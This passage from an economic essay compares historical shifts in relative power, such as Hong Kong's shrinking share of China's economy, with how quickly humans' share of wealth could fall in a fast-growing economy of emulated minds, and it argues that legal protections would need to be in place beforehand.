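The greatest difference between the historical cases and an emulation economy is probably speed. The population of the United States doubled about every 23 years in the early nineteenth century. Hong Kong's economy was equal to about 18 percent of China's in 1997 and just over 2 percent in 2020, so its relative size halved about three times in 23 years. If an emulation economy doubled every month and human wealth doubled every two months, humans' share would fall by the same proportion in six months. If the economy doubled every nine months and human wealth every 18 months, the same fall would take four and a half years.

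Hong Kong's residents had time to protest, vote and emigrate before their freedoms ended. A six-month shift would hardly leave time to bring a lawsuit to trial, so human courts and legislatures would have little chance to correct a bad term or respond to an early breach. Any protection for human property would have to be in place before the shift began. Emulations running a thousand times faster than humans would experience those six months as 500 years, so an agreement signed at the start could seem centuries old to them by the end.
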